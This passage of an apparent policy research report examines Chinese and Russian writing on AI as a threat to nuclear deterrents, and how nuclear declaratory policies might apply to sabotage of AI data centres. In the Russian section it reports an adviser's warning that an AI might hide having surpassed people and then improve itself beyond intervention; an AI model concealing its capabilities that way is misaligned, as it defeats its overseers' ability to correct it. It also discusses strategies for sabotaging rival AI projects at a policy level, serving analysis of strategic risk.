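The larger American fleet would be harder to track in full. If half of each fleet is at sea and an enemy has an even chance of tracking each boat, independently of the others, the enemy would have about a 13 per cent chance of tracking all three Chinese boats but less than a 1 per cent chance of tracking all seven American ones. A breakthrough in detection would probably expose every boat at once, which would reduce the larger fleet's advantage.

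Chinese analysts also see an opportunity for China, which could build such drones in large numbers and use them against American submarines. Others doubt that any country could make this work. A 2020 article in the Chinese journal *The Journal of International Studies* argued that no navy could deploy enough drones to cover the oceans, and that drones would struggle to hunt mobile launchers hidden in mountain caves and other remote places.

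### Drones, missile defence and cyberattack

A second group of writers worries less that an enemy could find China's nuclear weapons than that it could destroy or disable them without a nuclear attack. In July 2021 an opinion article in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), described drone swarms that could get through several layers of air defence and strike launchers, command posts and early-warning systems. The attacker would then have "unilaterally assured destruction", in contrast to mutually assured destruction. A 2019 article in a civilian journal had argued that America's growing ability to detect, track and attack missiles was already weakening mutual vulnerability.

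The 2020 sceptic replied that drones with conventional explosives cannot break reinforced silos and do not fly as far as ballistic missiles. That is a good argument about silos, but it doesn't apply to radars and communications, which are much softer targets. China could lose the ability to order retaliation with most of its missiles intact.

The same worry explains why Chinese scholars are, in Richter's judgement, especially wary of AI-assisted hacking. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, wrote in 2021 that such attacks could "paralyse" nuclear systems so quickly that a government would face pressure to use its weapons before it knew who had attacked. A 2020 article cited American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear weapons programme as a sign of what China might face. A third article recommended backup networks, stronger defences and a layout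 that is harder for outsiders to map.

In March 2025, researchers at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies described the Pentagon's introduction of AI into nuclear command as a threat to China's second-strike capability. They expect China to respond by making its missiles more mobile and better at penetrating defences.

### AGI as a disarming weapon

As Richter describes them, none of the articles in the survey claims that AGI would disarm China. This is partly because nine of the twelve expert articles Richter cites appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few strategists anywhere were writing about automated AI research. Those nine treat AI as a way to recognise targets, fly drones and find software flaws.

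| Claim | Who makes it | When | Chinese objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided sensing could find submarines and mobile missiles | Mostly civilian scholars | 2019 to 2024 | The oceans are too large and launchers can hide |
| AI, conventional weapons and missile defence could make a disarming strike thinkable | Military academics, *PLA Daily*, civilian scholars and, in general terms, the government | 2018 to 2025 | Drones cannot break silos |
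| AI-assisted hacking could disable nuclear command | Military and civilian researchers | 2020 to 2021 | AI also improves cyber defence |
| AGI as such could disarm China | No known official or military text | | |

Richter chose these articles to illustrate a debate, so they are not evidence of what share of Chinese strategists holds each view. The literature is also much larger than this selection. The European Leadership Network (2023) published a bibliography of Chinese-language work on AI and nuclear weapons. Still, the first three claims all concern particular technologies that a nuclear planner could study and counter. A Chinese officer could accept all three without thinking that the danger would arrive when an American company finished a particular model.

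### Government papers and AI in nuclear command

The Chinese government's fullest recent statement is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper the State Council Information Office released in November 2025. It accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking absolute strategic superiority. It also says that rapid advances in missile defence and in military uses of space, cyberspace and AI are "reshaping the traditional strategic offense-defense dynamic". To keep its deterrent effective, China is improving its early warning, command and control, ability to penetrate defences, speed of response and survivability.

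This comes close to the second claim, but it doesn't single out AI among the dangers. The white paper separately objects to technology restrictions and broken supply chains, which is a complaint about economic subordination. It therefore contains both fears that might motivate an attack on American AI, but it doesn't connect either to AGI.

The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls China's white paper on arms control the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years, but finds that it gives only a limited view of the reasons for China's nuclear build-up. The white paper also contains a new chapter on emerging fields, which the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era* interprets as a bid to shape international rules on AI, space and cyberspace.

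Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The white paper adds that command of China's nuclear forces is highly centralised and that units follow the orders of the Central Military Commission. These positions would still allow AI a large role. Software could screen radar data, separate false alarms from real ones and suggest responses, with a person making the final decision.

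Several Chinese experts see risks in putting AI into nuclear command. Models may be unreliable because there is almost no real data on nuclear attacks, and an enemy could feed them misleading information or circulate faked recordings of leaders. Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies argued in April 2025 that using AI this way would raise the risk of escalation.

Pressure to use nuclear weapons comes partly from the fear of a disarming strike. The Pentagon assesses that China is building sensors that would let it launch on warning, before incoming warheads explode. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by Chinese military scholars, treats rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert as prerequisites for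 developing the nuclear force further. If American AI makes Beijing fear for its deterrent, China is therefore more likely to prepare to launch faster than to attack American laboratories. That could also be dangerous, especially if a warning were false.

### How Beijing sees AGI

Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, places AGI close to the centre of Chinese policy. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that breakthroughs at the frontier of AI were a source of national power. Beijing and several provinces launched AGI initiatives from 2020, and in August 2025 the State Council included AGI-linked targets in its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. In Johnson's view, the government wants both AGI and wide adoption, and thinks each helps the other.

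Chan and Stokes, by contrast, give AGI a smaller role. In a study for CNAS, Stokes examines four rival interpretations of China's interest in AGI and concludes that the truth is probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He adds that AGI might never become the main goal in China.

China's latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, fits this mixed picture. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a translation in which the plan calls on the country to "explore pathways" towards AGI. The phrase comes at the end of a list that also includes robots, swarms and AI agents, and the next sentence calls for models suited to particular industries. If the government thought AGI would decide its survival, a plan that says so much about AI would probably give AGI more than half a sentence.

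Chinese researchers also disagree with American companies about how to reach AGI. Chang, Weber and Chou (2025) explain in *China's Embodied AI* that many favour "embodied" AI, which learns through robots and drones, as a path to AGI that does not depend on ever larger language models. Someone who believes this has less reason to despair at an American lead in language models, because language models may be the wrong way to reach AGI.

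Johnson's evidence shows that parts of the Chinese state want AGI, which is different from fearing that America's AGI would disarm or subjugate China. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* gives the most direct judgement on that fear. It finds that most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. They also think that open models, though weaker, will help China build influence abroad over the long run. Mazarr relies on other people's reports, and a gradual contest supports his own argument against MAIM, but Chan and Stokes reached similar conclusions by other routes.

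Delaney's estimate of a 70 per cent chance that China expects near-total disempowerment looks too high on present evidence. But Chinese awareness could grow quickly. Mazarr accepts that crossing a single dramatic threshold might change minds in either capital. The American policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in ChinaTalk, is relieved that China does not seem "AGI-pilled" but warns that a country that realises late what is at stake has to pay more to catch up. If so, an abrupt change of mind in Beijing would be more dangerous than a long-held belief, because China would have had no time to prepare a safer response than an attack.

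### Replies to American talk of strikes

MAIM itself seems to have drawn no official Chinese reply. Stokes's talk of striking Chinese data centres drew plenty of comment in September 2026.

Peng Jiahao, the Shanghai researcher whom Kankan News interviewed, objected that Americans were treating AGI like a nuclear weapon. He argued that AGI will be the foundation of almost all future technology, much like the internet, and that nobody would call the internet a weapon. This is only partly reassuring as an answer to Stokes, because if AGI does underlie almost all other technology, a country without it has a great deal to lose even if its missiles are safe.

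The most aggressive reply came from Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*. Hu wants China to treat any American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He says it should first hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, then targets in the United States, using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. He writes that China can easily afford these missiles, at a few hundred million yuan each. He does not discuss how Washington would know that the warheads were conventional. He also wants China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible.

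Hu writes that the United States might attack because China is overtaking it in more and more fields, but only if it thought China would not retaliate. He proposes ordinary deterrence by threat of retaliation. The targets would include American data centres because, in his scenario, the United States would have attacked China's first. His proposal has almost nothing to do with AGI. He presents himself as a private citizen and says that officials would never discuss such scenarios in public.

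Chinese officials said little about strikes. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in mid-September the foreign ministry rebuked the head of an American AI company who wanted Washington to hold back Chinese AI. The Chinese military's news site carried a ministry statement under a headline saying that spreading stories about an AI threat was in nobody's interest.

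By the end of the month the tone was friendlier. According to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the ministry said after a summit in the United States that Xi and President Trump had discussed AI in depth, and that China respected the Trump administration's decision to call AI "Super Intelligence". The new name makes it slightly harder to draw a red line at superintelligence, since American officials now use the word for all AI.

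### Whether any Chinese text proposes attacking a rival's AI

No published Chinese text is known to propose a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme. Hu comes closest, but he would attack American data centres only in retaliation. The strategists who fear for the nuclear deterrent recommend mobile missiles, better penetration of defences, backup networks and faster warning. Even those who write about offensive uses of AI have American submarines in mind as targets, not American laboratories. The white paper repeats China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and commits the country to "striking only after being attacked". Bombing a data centre in peacetime would plainly break that commitment, though a government might convince itself that secret hacking would not.

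How much can be inferred from this silence depends on what China would publish. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* notes that Chinese strategists and defence academics have produced thousands of commentaries, reports and articles, but the PLA has released no official guidance on how it would use AI in war and deliberately keeps its key terms vague. Richter likewise warns that China's secrecy about its nuclear plans limits what anyone can predict from such writing.

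Published Chinese texts are a better guide to common beliefs than to secret plans. Chinese newspapers did not report Volt Typhoon's hacking in advance, for example. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a secret plan to sabotage American AI, and that such a plan would have only a 10 per cent chance of leaving a public trace. Finding no trace should lower the analyst's estimate to just 18 per cent. Now suppose the analyst thinks there is also a 20 per cent chance that Chinese strategists widely believe AGI would disarm their country. That belief would be hard to keep out of thousands of articles, so it might have a 70 per cent chance of leaving a trace. Finding none should lower the estimate to about 7 per cent.

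Published Chinese writing on this threat is not always sincere. An officer may exaggerate the threat from American drone swarms to get a larger budget. The government complains of American superiority, but it also wants its enemies to believe that its missiles will survive an attack. Hu says openly that he writes to make Americans afraid of attacking.

Chinese authors also borrow a good deal from American sources. Hu takes his forecast of 1,000 warheads from the Pentagon and says he hopes it is right. He and *Guancha* both quote William Hartung's criticism of Stokes, and *Guancha* learned of Stokes's remarks from a Hong Kong newspaper. An article that repeats an American scenario may show only that its author reads American journals. The borrowing could still matter, because the idea that AGI might disarm a nuclear power is now common in Washington think tanks, and Chinese strategists could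 adopt it long before anyone builds AGI.

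## Russian writing on AI as a threat to the nuclear deterrent

Russia has far more nuclear weapons than China but is far behind it in AI, which might make Russia more likely to attack a rival's AGI project. Delaney's IAPS essay points out that Russia has no other way to compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in that position might even go to war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. Because Russia has almost no AI industry, it also has few AI data centres to lose if the victim attacks them in return.

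An attack mostly delays a rival's project. China might catch up during a year's delay, but Russia is too far behind. Russia could use the year to protect its missiles, but destroying the American laboratories would leave China in the lead, and Moscow might not feel much safer with a Chinese superintelligence across the border.

Russian strategists have feared a disarming strike for decades, and some now count AI among the technologies that could make one possible. Like their Chinese counterparts, they mostly use "AI" to mean sensors, drones and faster command systems.

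### A disarming strike without nuclear weapons

Russian military writers worry that the United States could destroy most of Russia's nuclear forces with precise conventional missiles and then shoot down whatever Russia launched in reply. Massicot (2021), in *Lengthening the bridge*, reviews four articles from *Military Thought*, the Russian General Staff's journal. In the first, from 2019, Major General Sterlin of the General Staff and two colonels name American missile defence and long-range precision weapons as serious threats, a view Massicot describes as standard in Russian strategy.

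In the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), signed in Moscow on 8 May, Russia and China accuse some nuclear states, plainly meaning the United States, of preparing a first strike that those states would call preventive or pre-emptive. They would then use missile defences against a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". The two governments see this as a bid for "strategic invulnerability".

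They fear the combination of a first strike and missile defences because improvements in the two multiply. For illustration, if a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads and missile defences stopped 80 per cent of the rest, about 18 would get through. If the strike destroyed 98 per cent and the defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest, fewer than four would. The joint statement does not mention AI when discussing this combination, but AI could plausibly improve both the strike and the defences.

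In their joint statement, Russia and China call the Golden Dome missile shield "deeply destabilizing" and object that it abandons the principle that offensive and defensive weapons have to be limited together. They also expect it to encourage weapons that disable missiles before launch, including by "non-kinetic" means, a term that usually covers hacking and jamming. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, reads the statement as accusing Washington of deliberately acquiring the ability to strike first.

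In the one sentence devoted to AI, the two governments call for more cooperation on its military uses, mainly through the international talks on autonomous weapons.

Putin and Xi repeated the complaint in Beijing on 20 May 2026, in a statement that calls Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to *Putin and Xi Say Trump's Plan for ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense System* (2026). They also called Washington irresponsible for failing to work on a replacement for New START, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). *No change in course* (Bogusz and Rodkiewicz, 2026) reports that China backed Russia's proposal to keep the treaty's limits on strategic weapons. The statement again presented AI as an area for cooperation, this time with a pledge that included military applications.

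Both statements are good evidence that the Russian government wants the world to think it fears a disarming strike. They are weaker evidence of how much it actually fears one, because the same complaint helps Russia justify its own new weapons and press Washington for limits on missile defence.

### Tracking launchers, attacking command systems and saving time

Much of Russia's land-based nuclear force moves on trucks, so its survival depends on an enemy being unable to track it. In lecture slides from April 2026, V. B. Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy describes American research into low-orbit satellites that could follow moving targets on the ground, and a planned network of about 550 military satellites. The slides also cover American drones that hunt submarines. One of them, the Sea Hunter, costs a tenth as much to build as a crewed ship and a fortieth as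 much to run.

Kozyulin discusses all this under the heading of AI and strategic stability. He does not name Russia's launchers and submarines as the targets, though that is easy to infer. He concludes in the slides that military AI gives states a reason to expand their arsenals quickly and that emerging technologies could bring "strategic invulnerability", the phrase Russia and China had used a year earlier.

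Some Russian officers want the same abilities for themselves. In the last of the articles Massicot reviews, from 2020, two retired colonels explain that ballistic missiles work best against fixed targets with known coordinates, and that mobile targets at long range are much harder to hit. The colonels propose AI-guided vehicles that could search for a target after launch and change course if they found a better one. Anyone who believes such a Russian weapon would work also has reason to fear an American version.

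A European Leadership Network survey of Russian writing also reports concern that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command posts.

Stefanovich (2025), a researcher at a Moscow institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, considers attacks on nuclear command systems, on the ground and in space, the greatest threat where cyber and space weapons overlap. These systems are well protected against hackers, but their original designers did not have satellites to defend. *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* treats this mainly as a problem of cyber and space security, and discusses AI separately as a tool for logistics and for interpreting data from satellites and early-warning radars. Stefanovich expects people to learn AI's limits through experience with it.

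Stefanovich is also suspicious of American calls for human control over AI in nuclear command, because the US military says it wants to use AI there. He writes that almost any new system can look to a rival like an attempt to gain a one-sided advantage. An American programme could therefore alarm Moscow even if it did not work.

Kozyulin's slides also warn of strategic *Zeitnot*, a chess term for running short of time on the clock, as armed forces hand intelligence and command work to AI. Kozyulin recalls how railways, the telegraph and mobilisation plans excited European general staffs before 1914, and compares military AI with trading programs that get an order confirmed in about three milliseconds. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence. Russian thinking puts more weight on coercion, pre-emption and early escalation,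 so AI systems built around Russian and Western assumptions could misread each other's signals. The argument is conceptual, and Zatsepina does not claim to show how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces.

Moscow was slow to react when Ukraine damaged Russia's nuclear warning system by striking early-warning radars at Armavir and Orsk on 23 and 26 May 2024. Russia's nuclear policy at the time allowed for nuclear use after attacks that undermined its ability to retaliate. According to SCEEUS's *The Ladder of Nuclear Escalation*, an American official voiced concern within days, while Moscow stayed silent until 3 June. Ukraine could not follow up with a disarming strike, so Russia could wait without much risk. Even so, the episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that Russia's tradition of pre-emption would lead it to start a war over a threat to its deterrent that existed only on an American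 company's computers.

### AGI as a question of control and independence

No known published Russian text argues that AGI as such would disarm Russia. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) summarises a 2021 article in *Military Thought* by Major General Burenok, one of the country's most prominent writers on military AI. Burenok expects AI to change the whole contest for power between states, including economic and cyber warfare. But Burenok thinks it "makes no sense" to create a general system that handles a wide range of tasks as a person does, because it would take too much labour and do each task less efficiently.

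The article is more than five years old, and general-purpose models have since made that judgement out of date. It still shows that a Russian general could think AI would transform war without expecting AGI to matter. Burenok also imagined AI designing new weapons and strategies with the help of quantum computers, which is closer to what American writers on superintelligence fear.

More recent Russian discussion treats AGI as a serious possibility, but the concern is losing control of it rather than losing the nuclear deterrent. At a Moscow seminar in December 2025, Yulia Tseshkovskaya, an adviser to the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, warned that an AI might hide that it had surpassed people and then improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene. PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025) reports that her greatest concern was losing control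 of superintelligence. She also said that states which built AI thoroughly into government and defence would gain significant strategic advantages, but the report of the seminar does not connect this to nuclear weapons.

In Forpost Severo-Zapad's *Future World and Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), the commentator Yakovenko says AI systems are moving towards AGI and expects breakthroughs "fraught with serious geopolitical consequences". His concern is vague, but closer to a fear of domination.

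Putin has likewise said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and in 2023 he warned against letting the West have a monopoly on AI, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West’s “AI monopoly”*. In November 2025 he called dependence on foreign AI models a matter of sovereignty, according to Sputnik's *Russia Cannot be Dependent on Foreign AI Networks, It's Matter of Sovereignty* (2025). The next month he discussed AI for defence with his Security Council, according to OECD's *Russia Discusses AI Development for National Defense* (2025). Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) describes a Kremlin meeting in April 2026 where he again discussed economic competitiveness and technological independence.

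A leader who talks this way wants a Russian AI industry. He may also fear subordination, but the kind a country tries to escape by building its own models and buying chips rather than by bombing a rival's AI projects.

The lack of public Russian writing on AGI and disarmament is limited as evidence. Tseshkovskaya said that Russian debate about AI regulation is mostly private. The European Leadership Network's survey finds that Russia's military writers and its international relations scholars only occasionally overlap. The people who hear most about superintelligence may therefore not be the people who plan for nuclear war, which would make it less likely that anyone has connected the two subjects in public.

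### What Russia could attack

No published Russian text is known to propose attacking a rival's AI projects either, but Russian officers write about striking other things that threaten the deterrent. Sterlin and his coauthors want conventional weapons to destroy enough American missile defences, especially those at sea, for Russian retaliation to get through. They also list fixed infrastructure, such as fuel and energy complexes, as targets. In 2021 the commander of Russia's ground forces wanted missiles that could destroy America's fast long-range strike weapons at the start of a war.

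A power station that supplies a data centre would fit Sterlin's category, but this is an inference, and the officers do not propose it. They are writing about a war that has already begun but has not yet turned nuclear, and their targets are weapons and infrastructure that matter in that war, not laboratories that might design better weapons later. The Russian defence ministry has more recently published a list of European arms factories it considers "legitimate targets", according to Statement's *Russia Warns Risk of Direct NATO Clash Is Growing*. Russian officials justify such threats by citing the factories' contribution to Ukraine's drone attacks, much as Iran justified hitting Amazon by citing the company's support for American operations.

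Russia has better means of sabotage than its weakness in AI suggests. Its spies carried out the SolarWinds hack, and Western governments blame it for disabling thousands of satellite modems across Europe as it invaded Ukraine in 2022. *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* finds that the Russian government puts significant emphasis on using AI in cyber and information operations. The skills that would let Russia damage an American project would also let it steal a model. Russia may therefore not meet Hendrycks and Khoja's condition for open war, which is that it can do neither.

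Western officials also suspect Russian intelligence of recruiting people to commit arson and plant incendiary parcels in Europe. Sabotage of undersea cables is harder to prove. In December 2024 a tanker carrying Russian oil damaged a power cable and several data cables between Finland and Estonia, apparently by dragging its anchor, but a Finnish court later ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the case. Cutting cables could isolate a data centre in Europe or the Gulf, but it would do little to stop an American developer from training a model at sites on the American mainland, which mostly communicate over land.

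Russia can also hit distant targets with conventional cruise missiles launched from bombers and submarines, an option China largely lacks. But the bombers also carry nuclear missiles, so using them would be risky for a state worried about its deterrent. Massicot notes that every bomber lost before a war turned nuclear would reduce Russia's nuclear strength.

### New missiles and Chinese chips

Russia's publicly stated response to American technology is mostly to build weapons that can survive or get past it. In June 2024 an audience member in Moscow asked Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of AI competition. He said it could, for decades to come, according to Reuters' *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era*. TASS's *Available nuclear deterrents to ensure Russia's security for decades to come*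 adds his caveat that Russia was studying developments elsewhere and drawing conclusions.

Ryabkov had an obvious reason to sound confident, but Russia's spending priorities are consistent with what he said. Stefanovich writes that Russia developed its new delivery systems in response to American missile defence. They include the Avangard, a hypersonic glider already in service, and the more exotic Burevestnik and Poseidon. After New START expired in February 2026, Putin called the development of Russia's nuclear forces an "absolute priority" (*Putin says developing Russia's nuclear forces 'absolute priority'*, 2026). Russian researchers have also looked for ways to use AI in those forces. The Russian International Affairs Council describes a 2015 proposal to automate supplies for mobile missile units, and *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*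 describes a model for diagnosing faults in missile equipment.

Alarming Russia could still be dangerous. A paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that the war in Ukraine has increased Russian doubts about whether its launchers and aircraft would survive a war with NATO. Russia might then feel forced to use nuclear weapons early to protect the rest of its deterrent. The paper adds that this is not inevitable, because mobile launchers, new missiles and better air defences could reduce the pressure. If American AI added to those doubts, Russia would be more likely to use nuclear weapons early in a war over something else than to raid an AI laboratory in peacetime.

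Russia is turning to China for AI itself. Lozinskaya (2026), in *Putin Xi Summit Reveals Friction*, reports that after the May 2026 summit Moscow said it hoped to run its flagship AI model on Chinese chips. This is in tension with Putin's talk of sovereignty, and China is short of computing power too. But Russia could still keep up by using Chinese chips and downloadable Chinese models.

Russia's dependence on China probably makes a Russian attack less likely for now. As long as China stays close behind the United States, neither is likely to gain a lead large enough to disarm Russia. If Russia attacked American AI, Washington could also retaliate against China, Russia's supplier, because it would suspect China first. Russia would have less reason to hold back if automated research let American developers pull far ahead of China, or if Beijing stopped sharing its best models. It would then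 be close to the position that Delaney, Hendrycks and Khoja describe, with a large arsenal to lose and no one to supply it with advanced AI.

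## What nuclear states say they would do after a non-nuclear attack

A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI has to guess whether the rival would respond with nuclear weapons. The main public evidence is declaratory policy, which is what a government says about when it would use nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia both say they might use them in response to a grave enough non-nuclear attack. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, though American officials doubt that it would keep the promise in every case.

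### American policy since 2018

The first Trump administration said in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The review described these as including, but not limited to, attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems.

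Officials played down the change. According to Defense News' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018), two of the review's main authors told reporters that the new wording did not affect when a president might order a nuclear strike. General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Pentagon had added only one sentence to the 2010 policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says there were two new sentences and calls them unprecedented because they greatly widen the definition of extreme circumstances. The officials were right that a president could already have ordered such a strike, but the new text gave foreign planners more reason to expect one.

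The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, published under the Biden administration, says that the fundamental role of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, but that they also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". It gives no examples of these other attacks. The administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and declaring that their sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack, but rejected both because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage.

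No full review has replaced the 2022 one. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March that there would be no formal posture review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good" (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). In August, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told reporters that declaratory policy had not changed (Breaking Defense, 2026). It is therefore a little unclear whether officials mean the 2018 or the 2022 wording. The difference matters for AI because only the 2018 wording names civilian infrastructure.

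The Pentagon is conducting a narrower review of nuclear strategy, which will recommend more options for limited nuclear use. In *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, Liang (2026) quotes Colby's complaint that a large nuclear strike could cause a catastrophe "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about", so a president might refuse to order one. Smaller weapons might make some American threats easier to believe. But a state that used one in response to an attack on a data centre would still be starting a nuclear war.

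### Russia's conditions for nuclear use

Russia's current doctrine, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 19 November 2024), allows Russia to use nuclear weapons after a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state" (Arms Control Association, *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*).

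Three other conditions could apply to an attack without nuclear weapons:

- Russia has reliable information that someone has launched ballistic missiles at its territory or its allies. The clause does not mention what kind of warhead they carry.
- An enemy's actions affect state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. The clause does not specify weapons, so hacking could qualify.
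- Aircraft, cruise missiles or drones take off in large numbers and cross the Russian border.

These conditions make nuclear use possible, and the president decides whether to order it. Oleg Krivolapov, an expert whose comments the Russian International Affairs Council collected, notes that the leadership will also decide what counts as a "massive" launch.

The doctrine separately lists military risks that nuclear weapons are meant to deter, including attacks on "environmentally hazardous facilities". Krivolapov takes this to mean nuclear power stations, dams and similar sites. Another expert, Pyotr Topychkanov, points out that the listed risks are not in themselves grounds for using nuclear weapons.

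### China's pledge and its possible exceptions

In its November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office repeats the promise not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". The passage makes no exception for attacks on China's nuclear forces. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) notes that Beijing has consistently repeated the pledge but has recently begun to say that its nuclear forces also safeguard "overall global strategic stability".

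Some Chinese officials privately insist that China would treat a conventional attack on its nuclear forces as a nuclear attack, according to an older Federation of American Scientists post, *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*. On that view, a nuclear reply would not be first use. Research published by the Belfer Center in 2015 found that Chinese strategists disagreed about what "first use" meant, and that China was allowing limited ambiguity about it.

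*China calls U.S. top nuclear threat to world* quotes a Pentagon assessment that China would probably consider a nuclear strike after a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command. The assessment also covers non-nuclear attacks that approximate "the strategic effects of a nuclear strike", which could include an attack on a purely civilian target. This is an American judgement, and no published Chinese policy confirms it.

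### Britain, France, India and Pakistan

In 2022 the leaders of Britain, France, China, Russia and the United States jointly affirmed that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". They did not limit "aggression" to nuclear attack.

Britain is deliberately vague about when it would use nuclear weapons. In 2021 it reserved the right to reconsider its assurance that it would not use them against non-nuclear states if emerging technologies threatened damage comparable to that from weapons of mass destruction. That could cover an attack made with AI, but it has little to do with an attack on a British data centre. France would use nuclear weapons to defend its "vital interests", which it does not define. India promises not to use them first but makes an exception for a major chemical or biological attack. Pakistan makes no such promise. General Khalid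 Kidwai, who ran its nuclear planning, once listed economic strangulation among the threats that might lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons, so an attack that crippled its economy could prompt a nuclear response even if it killed few people.

### Applying the texts to attacks on AI

The table shows how the texts would apply to three hypothetical attacks on each country. The entries interpret the texts' wording and do not predict what a president or party leader would do.

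| Attack | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers secretly ruin a training run | Very hard to fit under either review | Not covered, unless it also disrupts nuclear command | Not covered |
| Missiles destroy a remote data centre | Arguable in 2018, doubtful in 2022 | Covered if the missiles are ballistic or the attack is massive | Not covered |
| An attack blacks out a grid that feeds many data centres and cities | Plausible under both | Covered if it disrupts nuclear retaliation, otherwise arguable | Not covered by the pledge, but perhaps an exception in the Pentagon's view |

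For the United States, the amount of harm matters most. A ruined training run might cost a company a fortune without hurting anyone, while a long blackout could kill hospital patients and cut off water to whole cities. When the 2018 review appeared, Air & Space Forces Magazine gave serious damage to the power grid as an example of an attack that might bring a nuclear response. A remote data centre is infrastructure, which is on the 2018 list, but destroying it would not obviously be a "significant" or "strategic" attack.

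Under Russia's nuclear doctrine, the type of weapon used in an attack can matter more than the target. Read literally, the doctrine permits a nuclear response to one conventional ballistic missile aimed at an empty warehouse, but not to a few cruise missiles aimed at the country's best AI laboratory, unless losing the laboratory critically threatened Russian sovereignty. Given what Putin has said about AI and sovereignty, someone in the Kremlin could argue that it did, but the argument would be weak.

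*Superintelligence Strategy* ranks cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants below missile strikes on its sabotage ladder. But by the American standard of harm, blacking out a region could be much more serious than bombing an isolated data centre at night. A saboteur might hack the power supply because it seemed more restrained than bombing, and so make a nuclear reply more likely.

According to the 2022 review, the United States can launch its nuclear forces while an attack is under way but does not rely on doing so, because it has built them to withstand a first attack. A president could therefore wait to see what hit the data centre, which somewhat reduces the danger of mistaking conventional missiles for nuclear ones. A state less sure that its weapons would survive might not wait.

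Beliefs about AI could also change which attacks the American wording covers. The 2022 review covers attacks with "strategic effect", and most officials would not apply that phrase to an attack that made a training run fail. But a president who thought the run would have produced superintelligence might consider its loss as serious as the loss of a fleet.

None of the declaratory passages mentions AI laboratories or data centres. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside services such as energy and water, but the decision concerned government help with outages and cyberattacks and included no nuclear threat.

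### Whether anyone believes the threats

Ukraine has tested Russia's nuclear threats several times. In May 2024 it struck Russian early-warning radars, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its doctrine at the time allowed it to.

On 19 November 2024, the day Putin approved the new doctrine, Ukraine fired American ATACMS ballistic missiles at Russia's Bryansk region. The attack fit the doctrine's condition about ballistic missiles almost exactly. Two days later Russia fired its new nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

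The most serious test came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine attacked the bases of Russia's long-range bombers with drones launched from trucks inside Russia. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed roughly half of those. Russia again replied with conventional weapons.

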